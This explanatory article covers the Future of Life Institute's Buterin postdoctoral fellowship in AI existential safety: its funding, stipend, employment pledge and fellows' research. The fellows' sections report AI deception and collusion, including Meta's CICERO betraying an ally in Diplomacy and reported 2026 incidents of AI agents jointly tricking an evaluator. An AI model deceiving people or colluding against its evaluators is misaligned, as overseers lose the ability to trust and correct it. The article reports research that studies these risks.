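# The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety

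## What is the fellowship, and where does its money come from?

The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is a grant for researchers with a PhD who want to work at a university on preventing artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, launched it in September 2021 with money from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page lists four fellows, one from the class of 2022, one from 2023 and two from 2024. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for reopening.

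FLI was founded in 2014. It makes grants, runs public outreach and lobbies governments about the technologies it considers most dangerous, chiefly AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk funded its early grants, which FLI describes on its *Finances* page as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

A postdoc is a fixed-term research job that a scientist takes after the PhD and before any permanent academic post. Usually a professor hires the postdoc with money from a research grant, and the grant determines the topic. A fellowship pays the researcher's salary separately, so the researcher can work on something for which the professor has no money. That suits a funder who thinks a subject is neglected, and FLI wrote in June 2021 that the gravest risks receive "remarkably little funding and attention relative to their importance". It wanted the fellowships to strengthen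 the supply of people able to work on those risks. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was then FLI's president, said on FLI's podcast that a grant of this sort had changed his own career early on.

FLI now also says it pays people at universities because it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that build AI and hold shares in them. FLI's fellows have no such stake, and FLI has tried to keep it that way by asking them to promise half their pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing.

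### What counts as AI existential safety research

FLI's definition of AI existential safety covers two kinds of work. It is based on the idea of an existential catastrophe, an event such as extinction that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential.

One is analyzing the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which research would do most to prevent it. A fellow might list technical problems and argue that solving them would lower the risk, or argue that someone else's list is misguided. A fellow might also identify a property of AI systems that makes catastrophe significantly more or less likely, and find a way to measure it.

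The other kind is technical work on a remedy that could, if it succeeds, help reduce the risk from highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels". FLI's examples include interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) and verification (checking that a system meets a specification). These count to the extent that they help researchers judge whether a system could later cause a catastrophe, in situations that may differ from those in which they examined it. FLI also lists the design of objectives that give an AI system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources, mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI, and protection of AI systems against cyberattack. Building benchmarks for problems that the first kind of research has identified also qualifies.

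Some AI safety work does not automatically qualify. FLI considers it valuable to prevent self-driving cars from colliding, or to stop software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, but places such work outside the fellowship's scope because the harms are not existential. Work that makes AI more capable in general, such as improving generative models, does not automatically qualify either. Any of this research can still qualify if the researcher pursues it as part of "a coherent plan" for generalising the results and using them to reduce existential risk.

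So the definition sorts projects by purpose at least as much as by subject. Two people could propose much the same interpretability study and only one qualify, depending on the argument that connects it to catastrophe. This leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement and probably favours applicants who already think about AI in FLI's terms. The technical branch is also less demanding than "extremely low levels" suggests, since a project need only help to reach those levels.

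### The Buterin gift

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that began as an internet joke and whose price depends mostly on its community's enthusiasm. Its creators sent Buterin half of the supply to help promote it, according to a post of his covered in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. The price soared in 2021, and Buterin gave tokens to charities, including FLI.

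In June 2021 FLI announced that it would use some of the money for a $25 million, multi-year grants programme to reduce existential risk in general. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, wrote that the programme would support work that reduces the risk directly, prevention of political events that wreck international cooperation, efforts to improve that cooperation, and the development of hopeful visions of the long-term future. FLI split the programme into Shiba Inu Grants for projects and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships for people, and would pay both in ordinary currency.

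FLI's first plan for the fellowships tentatively included summer programmes for high-school students and internships for undergraduates. FLI also had in mind a postdoctoral fellowship that would open in September and support computer scientists for three years at institutions of their choice. On 21 September 2021, FLI announced only two fellowships in AI existential safety, one for PhD students and one for postdocs, as CoinDesk (2021) reported that week. The first postdocs were due to start in autumn 2022.

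Three figures circulate for the size of Buterin's gift, and they measure different things. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a website that tracks advocacy groups, lists $665.8 million. That was the tokens' market value when FLI received them, which is how a non-profit records a donated asset, regardless of what it later sells for. The figure is consistent with FLI's 2021 tax return, summarized on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which shows $670.5 million in contributions from all donors.

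The second figure, $549.5 million, is FLI's total revenue for 2021, which is contributions plus $2.6 million of investment income, minus $123.6 million lost on selling assets. The summary does not break the loss down by asset, but FLI had net assets of only $2.4 million at the end of 2020, so nearly all of the loss must trace back to the gift. Such a loss is roughly what one would expect, because selling a huge stock of a thinly traded token pushes its price down.

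The remaining figure, about $500 million, is a plausible round estimate of the cash FLI got for the tokens. If the whole 2021 loss was on the tokens, they brought in about $542 million. If the further $90 million FLI lost on asset sales in 2022 was also all on tokens, the proceeds drop to about $452 million.

On any of these counts the $25 million programme was a small part of the gift, under 4 percent of its value on arrival.

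### How FLI is funded now

Before the gift, FLI was a small organisation, with a total income of $482,479 in 2020.

| Year | Contributions received | Grants made | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | at most $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $372.7 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $7.3 million | $5.1 million |
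| 2025 | $45.2 million | $26.7 million | $4.3 million |

FLI lost or gave away half a billion dollars in 2022. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, $150.8 million of this was investment losses, and almost all the rest was grants. The largest traceable grant went to a related organisation, the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database of grants, lists $162,587,667 from FLI to establish the foundation. Lightcone's first tax return, for 2022, which Siviq reproduces, reports the same sum as income from a related organisation. Lightcone's four directors at the time, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board, so at least 44 percent of that year's grants stayed under the control of people who ran FLI.

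Since then the money has been coming back to FLI. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 report $21.1 million in contributions, of which $21.05 million arrived as investments. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* profile lists a grant to FLI of exactly the latter amount, which suggests that the investments came from Lightcone. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 name Lightcone as the source of $45,197,838 and note that one donor supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue. FLI also has to disclose large donors in Germany, where it is a registered lobbyist, and its entry in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) describes the Lightcone money as an unrestricted donation.

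FLI gets most of its money from Lightcone, which started out with money from FLI, nearly all of it originally Buterin's. Unless Lightcone has found other large donors since 2022, his 2021 gift still pays for most of what FLI does. FLI describes part of the gift as an endowment, which it says guarantees its independence. It accepts no donations from AI companies or Big Tech and no government funding.

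Grants rose from $7.3 million in 2024 to $26.7 million in 2025, but both sets of accounts put all grants on one line, so they don't show how spending on fellows changed. The postdoctoral fellowship can only be a small part of the total. Four fellows at once, on stipends of $80,000, would cost $320,000 a year, or about 1.2 percent of the 2025 figure. Lightcone alone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, after the fellowship's first class, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be what has kept the number of fellows at four.

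FLI runs the Buterin fellowships "in partnership with" the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), a non-profit with which Tegmark works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark described building open-source tools for this with BAIF. It is unclear what BAIF contributes to the fellowships. FLI's fellowship page mentions the partnership in one sentence, without stating who selects the fellows or who pays. The 2025 accounts list BAIF as a related organisation that owed FLI $163,034 because FLI had covered payroll and other costs on its behalf under a cost-sharing agreement. These shared expenses are not evidence that BAIF helps fund the fellowships.

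### Buterin's break with FLI's politics

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he was no longer closely aligned with FLI, and that his old donation should not be taken as support for its current political stance on AI. CryptoPotato reports that he worries large political campaigns for AI safety could backfire. If governments and corporations fight for control of the technology, the result could be authoritarian rule or a worldwide backlash. He prefers to fund defensive technology, and said he had committed about $40 million to it.

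FLI's spending gives some support to the idea that it has become more of a campaigning organisation. Its marketing and communications costs tripled from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025. But its grants grew even faster, so campaigning has not displaced grantmaking, at least by this measure. Buterin objected to the political campaigning, which is very different from paying postdocs to study AI risk at universities, even if the same organisation does both.

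Buterin's change of mind gives him no control over the money. FLI describes the 2021 gift as unconditional, and the auditors found no donor-imposed restrictions on any of its net assets at the end of 2025. FLI calls Buterin its "largest donor by far" and says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. It later announced that it would skip the autumn 2026 round. It did not mention his post, and said only that it wanted to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction.

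## What does a fellow receive, and what must a fellow promise?

A fellow at a university in the US, UK or Canada receives $80,000 a year to live on, plus up to $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Elsewhere, FLI adjusts these amounts to local conditions. The fellowship runs for three years, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), but FLI renews it annually, and only after a satisfactory progress report.

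A full term comes to $270,000, made up of a $240,000 stipend and $30,000 in research funds. CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), a notice from an AI safety research centre at UC Berkeley, lists the research fund as $10,000 a year. FLI's wording could also mean a single payment of $10,000, which would make the total $250,000.

FLI's fellowship page now lists the same amounts but doesn't mention the three-year term. The term still seems to apply, because two outside notices of the most recent call include it. ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* gives three years with annual renewal, and the University at Albany's notice to its own researchers gives "up to 3 years".

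### Applying for the fellowship

An applicant must first find a mentor at the host institution, normally a professor. The mentor must commit in writing to supporting the applicant's AI existential safety research, according to a listing by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The mentor must also make sure that the fellow has office space and is welcomed into the local research community. This is sensible, because a postdoc with outside money and a separate topic could easily end up isolated. Fellows are expected to attend FLI's workshops, where they meet other researchers in the field.

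Applicants who don't know a suitable professor can look through the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Existential Safety Community*, an online directory of researchers that fellows join automatically. On FLI's podcast in 2021, Tegmark suggested asking professors whether they would like "a free postdoc". Daniel Filan, then on FLI's grants team, said on the same episode that the fellowship could suit people moving from industry or another field as well as new PhDs.

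The applicant and the host can be in any country, but some hosts add a step to the application process. Albany's research office submits the application for the researcher, and its internal deadline for the last call was 19 December 2025, more than two weeks before FLI's.

FLI has held five calls. The table matches each deadline with the class due to start that year or the next.

| Application deadline | Class | Postdoctoral fellows listed by FLI |
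|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2021 | 2022 | 1 |
| 2 January 2023 | 2023 | 1 |
| 2 January 2024 | 2024 | 2 |
| 6 January 2025 | 2025 | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | 2026 | 0 |

The first date comes from the *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021). The second comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post in which Chen and Jin, two PhD fellows, advertised the next round. An account called mmfli posted the third call on the same forum. The fourth deadline appears in *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter from late 2024.

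Little changed from one call to the next. After the first round, FLI moved the deadline from November to January, which gives people finishing a PhD a little longer to arrange a host. The first two calls were for appointments starting the following autumn, and the third had no fixed start date. The stipend stayed at $80,000 throughout, so inflation has reduced its value.

FLI has published little about how it chooses fellows. Jones reported that in the first round, an external panel of 25 academics selected nine people from almost 100 applications to the PhD and postdoctoral programmes combined. Eight of the nine were PhD students. The overall success rate was roughly one in eleven, but outsiders can't work out the rate for postdocs without a breakdown of the applications. Filan said he had no particular budget and didn't expect to run out of money for "really good applicants", so either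 few postdocs applied or the panel found few of them good enough. FLI does not seem to have released comparable figures for later rounds.

### The employment pledge

Every new fellow must confirm a short statement, printed on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fellowship page, that includes the promise to donate half of one's pay. The fellow also acknowledges FLI's assessment that moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies is "a net negative for humanity". Strictly speaking, the fellow only has to be aware of this assessment and could sign while disagreeing with it.

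The pledge applies to companies that are racing to build AGI or ASI and are not pushing for strong binding regulation of AI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, would far surpass them. A company that was racing to build either one but also pushing for such regulation would be exempt.

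The pledge names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI only as examples, so a fellow who joined another company would have to judge whether it met the conditions. FLI's first AI Safety Index, for which independent experts assessed companies' safety practices, covered the same five companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes the results as sobering.

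The pledge also covers jobs on safety teams. This is its most contentious part, because a company would most likely want someone with a fellow's training on its safety team.

A fellow who takes the job within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options. The donation goes to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI.

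Suppose a former fellow joins OpenAI for $300,000 a year in salary and $200,000 in stock. They would have to donate $150,000 in cash and $100,000 in stock, and would keep $250,000 before tax. At a flat tax rate of 35 percent, they would be left with $162,500 if the whole donation were tax-deductible and $75,000 if none of it were.

Even after the donation, this fellow's pre-tax pay would be more than three times the fellowship stipend. The pledge makes a company job much less lucrative, but someone choosing purely on pay would often still take one. In one year, charities would receive nearly as much from this fellow as FLI spends on a fellow over three years.

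It is unclear how long the donations last. The two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job, and the monthly donations have no end date. Read literally, they continue for as long as the fellow stays at the company, but FLI may have meant them to stop two years after the fellowship ends. If the fellow in the example started the job one year after the fellowship and stayed for five years, they would owe $1.25 million on the literal reading and $250,000 on the other.

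The published wording also doesn't say how FLI would enforce the pledge. It doesn't require a former fellow to send FLI payslips or receipts, and it states no penalty for keeping the money. FLI would already have paid out the whole fellowship by then, so it could not withhold anything. Whether FLI could sue probably depends on the grant paperwork and the country. The pledge may rely mostly on the fellow's honesty and concern for their reputation.

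The pledge does not specify when a fellow must hand over half of any company stock, which employees often receive in instalments over several years. It is also unclear how the pledge applies to someone who leaves the fellowship early for a company job.

### Who has to keep the pledge?

The pledge was probably a late addition. Jones's account of the first round, Chen and Jin's of the second and mmfli's of the third all describe the money in some detail but don't mention a pledge. The current wording also includes xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, so the class of 2022 can't have agreed to this version, and the class of 2023 almost certainly didn't.

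The pledge was on FLI's page by the call that closed in January 2026, but the exact date FLI introduced it is not public. Earlier notices don't mention the pledge, but this is only moderate evidence that it did not exist, because ResearchConnect and Albany also left it out of their notices of the January 2026 call. There is therefore some doubt about whether it applied to the class of 2024.

FLI requires the promise from people receiving an award and does not say on the page that it extends to those who already held one, so earlier fellows are probably not bound by it. FLI lists no postdoctoral fellows after the class of 2024, so quite possibly no postdoc has ever made the promise. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page has the same promise and lists five fellows from the classes of 2025 and 2026.

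The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page does not include the requirement. This is a little odd, because a governance researcher on an AI company's policy team would seem to have at least as serious a conflict of interest as an interpretability researcher on its safety team.

### Is company safety work a net negative?

The pledge serves FLI's aim of avoiding financial conflicts of interest. A researcher who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to criticize it, and one who already works there and owns its stock has even more to lose. Taking away half the pay weakens both incentives to stay quiet but doesn't remove them. The former fellow keeps the other half of the stock, and the pledge does not cover shares that a fellow already owns or paid consulting during the fellowship.

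Conflicts of interest alone don't show that a safety researcher at a company does more harm than good. Cancer researchers at drug companies have conflicts of interest too, and some develop useful drugs. FLI needs a further argument, perhaps that safety teams make dangerous products easier to release or make a reckless company look responsible. The fellowship page gives only the conclusion, but FLI's leaders have come closer to an argument elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Filan (2025) that large companies without oversight were developing AGI in an unsafe race. In the annual report, Tegmark and Aguirre wrote that the profit motive pushes companies to cut corners on safety.

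There appears to be no public debate about the pledge, but some researchers have shown by their careers that they think safety work inside companies is worth doing. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful AI. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue much the same research, as Fortune (2024) reported. FLI could cite his resignation as proof that companies put products before safety, but Leike evidently concluded that he should change companies rather than leave the industry.

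The general argument for working at an AI company is that these companies have the most capable models and decide how to train and release them. A safety researcher there can study those models closely and may influence the decisions. Companies also train far more newcomers than FLI's postdoctoral fellowship ever has. Anthropic's own AI safety fellowship has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65 percent of them have published work from it. But these fellows work on questions that Anthropic considers a priority, and FLI could reasonably argue that this is why the field needs researchers whom companies don't pay.

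FLI used to be more relaxed about where fellows worked afterwards. On the 2021 podcast, Tegmark said he hoped fellows would become professors or work in companies, where they could supervise newcomers to the field.

The pledge could also put off good applicants. Strong candidates are the most likely to get offers from AI companies, and even those who plan to stay in academia may not want to commit years in advance to giving up half the value of such an offer. FLI would presumably be happy to lose applicants who wanted the fellowship mainly as a route to OpenAI, but less happy to lose those who agreed with it about the risks and wanted to keep their options open. The pledge is probably a stronger deterrent to people who want the money than to people who believe they can do good from inside a company, since the latter can still take the job and could direct the donations to AI safety charities.

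The lack of postdoctoral fellows in 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence for this worry, because FLI found PhD fellows in both years and the pledge is on the PhD page too. But a new PhD student is several years from the job market, so the promise may feel like less of a sacrifice to them than to a postdoc who could take a company job right away. It is impossible to tell without application numbers from before and after the pledge.

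### Do any of the companies push for strong regulation?

FLI does not define "strong binding AI regulation" on the fellowship page, but Aguirre's interview with Filan gives a good idea of what it means. He wants a mandatory licence for the most capable AI systems, with stricter safety requirements for more powerful systems. A disinterested third party would carry out or check the safety evaluations, and companies would need that party's approval to deploy a system. He also called for a pause in AGI development. Voluntary promises would not be enough. When 16 companies announced safety commitments before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded that "goodwill alone is not sufficient".

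The companies' staff moved somewhat closer to FLI's position in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control.

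This probably falls short of what FLI wants. The signatories did not ask for licensing or for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had talked to "don't want a pause". Tools for slowing down would amount to binding regulation only if governments later made companies use them. The signatories also signed as individuals, while the pledge concerns what companies push for, although that distinction is weak when a chief executive signs alongside several co-founders.

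On a looser reading of "strong", Anthropic would have the best claim to an exemption. xAI would have the weakest on this evidence, since Nolan mentions no signatories from it. But the pledge has no procedure for removing a company from the list, so a former fellow who joined Anthropic and thought it now qualified would have to persuade FLI.

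## Who were the fellows, and what did they work on?

FLI's four postdoctoral fellows worked on quite different subjects, from the logic of cooperation between computer programs to the internal structure of neural networks.

| Fellow | Class | Host institution | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan Stiennon | 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | Andrew Critch |
| Peter S. Park | 2023 | MIT | Max Tegmark |
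| Nandi Schoots | 2024 | Oxford | Alessandro Abate |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | 2024 | Harvard (planned) | David Krueger and Hidenori Tanaka |

A full three-year term would have ended around autumn 2025 for Stiennon and autumn 2026 for Park, and would run into 2027 for the class of 2024. These are estimates, because FLI does not list when fellows started or finished.

### Nisan Stiennon

Stiennon finished a PhD in algebraic topology at Stanford in 2013, nine years before his fellowship class. According to *Nisan Stiennon*, a short biography from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he spent four of those years as a software engineer at Google, working on YouTube's recommendation system. In 2018 he joined OpenAI's alignment team. He later left OpenAI for independent research and then a university. FLI now discourages the opposite move with its pledge.

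He did his best-known work at OpenAI, before the fellowship. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two summaries and trained a model to predict their choices. They then used its predictions as the reward for training another model to write summaries. OpenAI later used much the same method to train ChatGPT.

In 2021 Stiennon turned to game theory, with a grant and a summer fellowship from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that tries to prevent AI from causing severe suffering. As a Buterin fellow he planned to study how human and artificial agents cooperate, compete and bargain. Critch, his mentor, had spent years on one version of this problem, in which the agents are programs that can read each other's code. The papers on it discussed here are not Stiennon's, but they illustrate the field he joined.

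### Two programs that can read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more, whatever the other does. So two players who care only about their own scores both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

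Now suppose each player writes a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Tennenholtz introduced this setting in 2004, and Kalai and colleagues developed a similar one in 2010. Tennenholtz showed that the players can cooperate if both submit a program that cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

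This check is fragile, because two programs that always behave the same way would defect against each other if one had an extra blank line. Critch (2016) instead considered programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. Bárász, LaVictoire and others had already worked out how such programs would behave with unlimited computing power, and Critch extended the idea to programs with limited computing power.

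*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes one such program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). DUPOC searches every proof up to a certain length. If it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent who defects, so nobody can exploit it.

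It is much less obvious what happens when DUPOC plays a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on forever. It seems that neither copy could finish such a proof, so both should defect. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95 percent guessed that both copies would defect.

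The copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Here C stands for "both copies cooperate" and □C for "there is a proof of C". By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove □C → C can also prove C. With DUPOC, □C → C is easy to prove, because if there is a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The theorem then guarantees a proof of C. Critch showed that this still works when the programs can only search for proofs of limited length.

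A sentence that refers to itself removes the endless regress. Let S be the sentence "if S can be proved, both copies will cooperate". If there were a proof of S, there would also be a proof that both copies cooperate, and the copies would find it and cooperate. So if S can be proved, both copies will cooperate. That statement is S, so this argument proves S, and the copies therefore cooperate.

The same reasoning can also lead to defection. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") looks friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. But if there is a short proof that two copies of CUPOD defect, both will find it and defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so two copies of CUPOD get 1 point each, while two copies of DUPOC get 2 each.

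Critch and colleagues think institutions could behave in a similar way. Two companies could inspect each other's policies and staff, and each could have a firm internal rule to cooperate once it knows that the other will. Signing a statement that they will cooperate could then be enough to make them do so, without any contract to enforce it. But real companies rarely have rules that firm, and inspectors can miss things.

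The programs are also far from practical use. The time needed to check every string of text for a proof grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although Critch and colleagues expect better search methods to help a lot. They left ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved that one in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

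Duclaux and colleagues also looked at programs that have only partial information about each other, which is closer to the situation of real AI systems. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. Cooperation can be harmful when one AI system checks another's work, because the two could hide each other's mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model this kind of collusion, so their results are a reason to be careful about how much information such systems should have about each other.

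Stiennon's contribution to this field is hard to judge because no paper from his fellowship is easy to find. It is also unclear where he went afterwards. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page does not list him among its researchers, research fellows or alumni, but parts of the page are years out of date (it lists one professor as moving to Princeton in July 2018), so his absence doesn't mean much.

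### Peter S. Park

Peter S. Park is a mathematician and cognitive scientist who finished his PhD at Harvard in 2023. His main question, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dr. Peter S. Park*, is whether people will regret handing over their decisions to AI systems that outperform them at most work, which they may not be able to undo. He planned to study the question with experiments on current AI systems, evidence from evolution and history, and mathematical models of a future led by AI.

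Park's mentor, Tegmark, sat on the board of FLI, which awarded the fellowship. This is a little awkward, and FLI does not explain on its fellowship page how it handles such cases.

Park is best known as lead author of the survey *AI Deception*, which he wrote with Simon Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks. They posted the first version in August 2023. Fellowships in that round were due to start in the autumn, so Park had probably done much of the work before his began.

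The survey defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own, as long as it regularly misleads people in a way that helps it get some result. The definition avoids a difficult philosophical argument, but it is also very broad. It could cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users as well as one that hides a plan from them.

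The main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta had tried to make CICERO largely honest and said that CICERO would not intentionally betray its allies. Park and colleagues examined its games and found that it did. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to protect England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that England trusted France and that they could attack.

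Some of CICERO's broken promises are weaker evidence because it kept recalculating its plans, so it could offer help it planned to give and then drop the plan when another move looked more profitable. The attack on England is harder to explain away because CICERO had arranged the betrayal before making the promise. Still, Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and Meta pointed out that CICERO was a research project trained only to play this game. The example is good evidence that developers can try to make a system honest and fail, but not very good evidence about how an AI system would behave when its task doesn't involve betrayal.

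Later evidence is more worrying on that point. Duclaux and colleagues cite incidents, reported by OpenAI and METR in 2026, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

The survey recommends strict risk assessments for AI systems capable of deception, "bot-or-not" laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and more funding for research on detecting and reducing deception. The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for the risk assessments and the research. Bot-or-not laws wouldn't have helped, because the people running the evaluations already knew they were dealing with AI.

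In October 2023 Park and Tegmark posted *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, which more clearly falls within the fellowship. They wanted to know why people worried about AI's current harms and those worried about its future dangers so often fight each other instead of AI companies. They built a game-theoretic model in which some people lose out to AI now and others lose out later.

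The basic logic can be shown with a much simpler inequality than their model. Suppose an illustrator is losing work to AI today, and an accountant expects to lose L dollars to it in ten years. Supporting the illustrator's campaign would cost the accountant c dollars now and raise the chance of stopping both losses by p. If the accountant values a future dollar at d times a present one, helping is worthwhile when d × p × L is greater than c. If L is $200,000, p is one percentage point and d is one half, the accountant should be willing to spend up to $1,000.

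Park and Tegmark conclude that people threatened later are more likely to help if they realise how serious the threat is, believe the campaign can succeed, and care enough about their own future. They found some preliminary support for this in history. But the model assumes that everyone faces a common threat, and the two camps disagree partly about whether that is true. An illustrator, for example, may just want better copyright laws, and could get them without slowing down AI.

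Park also tried campaigning himself, founding a non-profit called StakeOut.AI with Harry Luk and a third person. It ran a webinar for people in Hollywood, sent comments to US government agencies, and started one petition to ban deepfakes and another to ban superintelligence. This was the alliance between present and future victims that his paper recommended. According to *Podcast interview series featuring Dr. Peter Park*, StakeOut.AI dissolved in late February 2024 because no grantmaker would fund it. Park's fellowship stipend could not support a whole organisation.

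Peter S. Park's later career is unclear. An undated profile on The Conversation describes him as a Buterin fellow, a postdoc in Tegmark's group and director of StakeOut.AI. The profile is probably out of date, since StakeOut.AI no longer exists.

### Nandi Schoots

Schoots did her PhD in a joint group at King's College London and Imperial College London, supervised by Peter McBurney and Murray Shanahan. In her profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety training programme, she writes that she was one of the main organisers of the first AI Safety Camp. She hopes to find natural laws that make highly specific predictions and hold in many contexts.

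At Oxford, Nandi Schoots works on the science of deep learning. She studies how neural networks learn, what they learn, and how to use that knowledge to control them. Her Future of Life Institute biography also lists research on preventing AI agents from communicating secretly or colluding.

One of her projects is about training neural networks so that they are easier to understand. A network consists of layers of simple units, and there are normally so many connections between them that it is hard to study one part in isolation. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tried to divide networks into modules that interact little with each other. This was probably fellowship work, because Schoots and her mentor, Abate, are both co-authors and the date falls within her likely term.

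The researchers measured a network's modularity by squaring all its weights and calculating what share of the total lay on connections within modules. That share would be 25 percent in a network with four equal modules and evenly spread weights, and 100 percent if the modules were completely separate. Ordinary trained networks were badly entangled, so the researchers added a penalty during training that increases the share.

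The resulting networks had smaller and more separate circuits, the groups of connections that carry out a particular task. The team tried this on image classifiers, small networks that do arithmetic, and language models. The approach is appealing because it avoids having to untangle a finished network. But a separate module can still be too complicated for anyone to understand, and AI companies would only train their largest models this way if it didn't reduce performance much.

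Both biographies place Schoots at Oxford. A full term would last into 2027, so she may well still be there.

### Ekdeep Singh Lubana

Lubana finished a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2024. He studied how attempts to regulate AI risk could fail. For example, a model might suddenly gain an ability its developers didn't test for, or a fix applied after training might not remove a flaw. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, he planned to go to Harvard's Center for Brain Science and work on better tests, predicting what AI agents will be able to do, and using interpretability to monitor risks.

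A 2025 paper that he co-authored, *Projecting Assumptions* by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, deals with a popular interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a piece of text, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, or vector. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions and rewrites each state as a combination of just a few of them:

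x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with most of the z's equal to zero.

Here x is the model's state, the d's are the directions, and each z measures how strongly its direction is present. Researchers hope each direction will match a concept people can recognise, such as a city or a programming language.

Hindupur and colleagues showed that the design of the autoencoder affects which concepts it can find. In a common design, a direction switches on whenever the state falls on one side of a flat boundary. That works badly for a concept surrounded by other concepts, because no flat boundary can separate it from all of them. Another design always uses the same number of directions, which may be too many for a simple concept and too few for a complicated one. The researchers built an autoencoder without either restriction, and it found concepts that the other designs had missed.

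This matters if people want to use interpretability to monitor dangerous models, as Lubana does. If an autoencoder finds no sign of a concept such as deception, the model may still have that concept in a form the autoencoder can't detect. Trying several designs would help, but researchers still wouldn't know whether they had found every concept.

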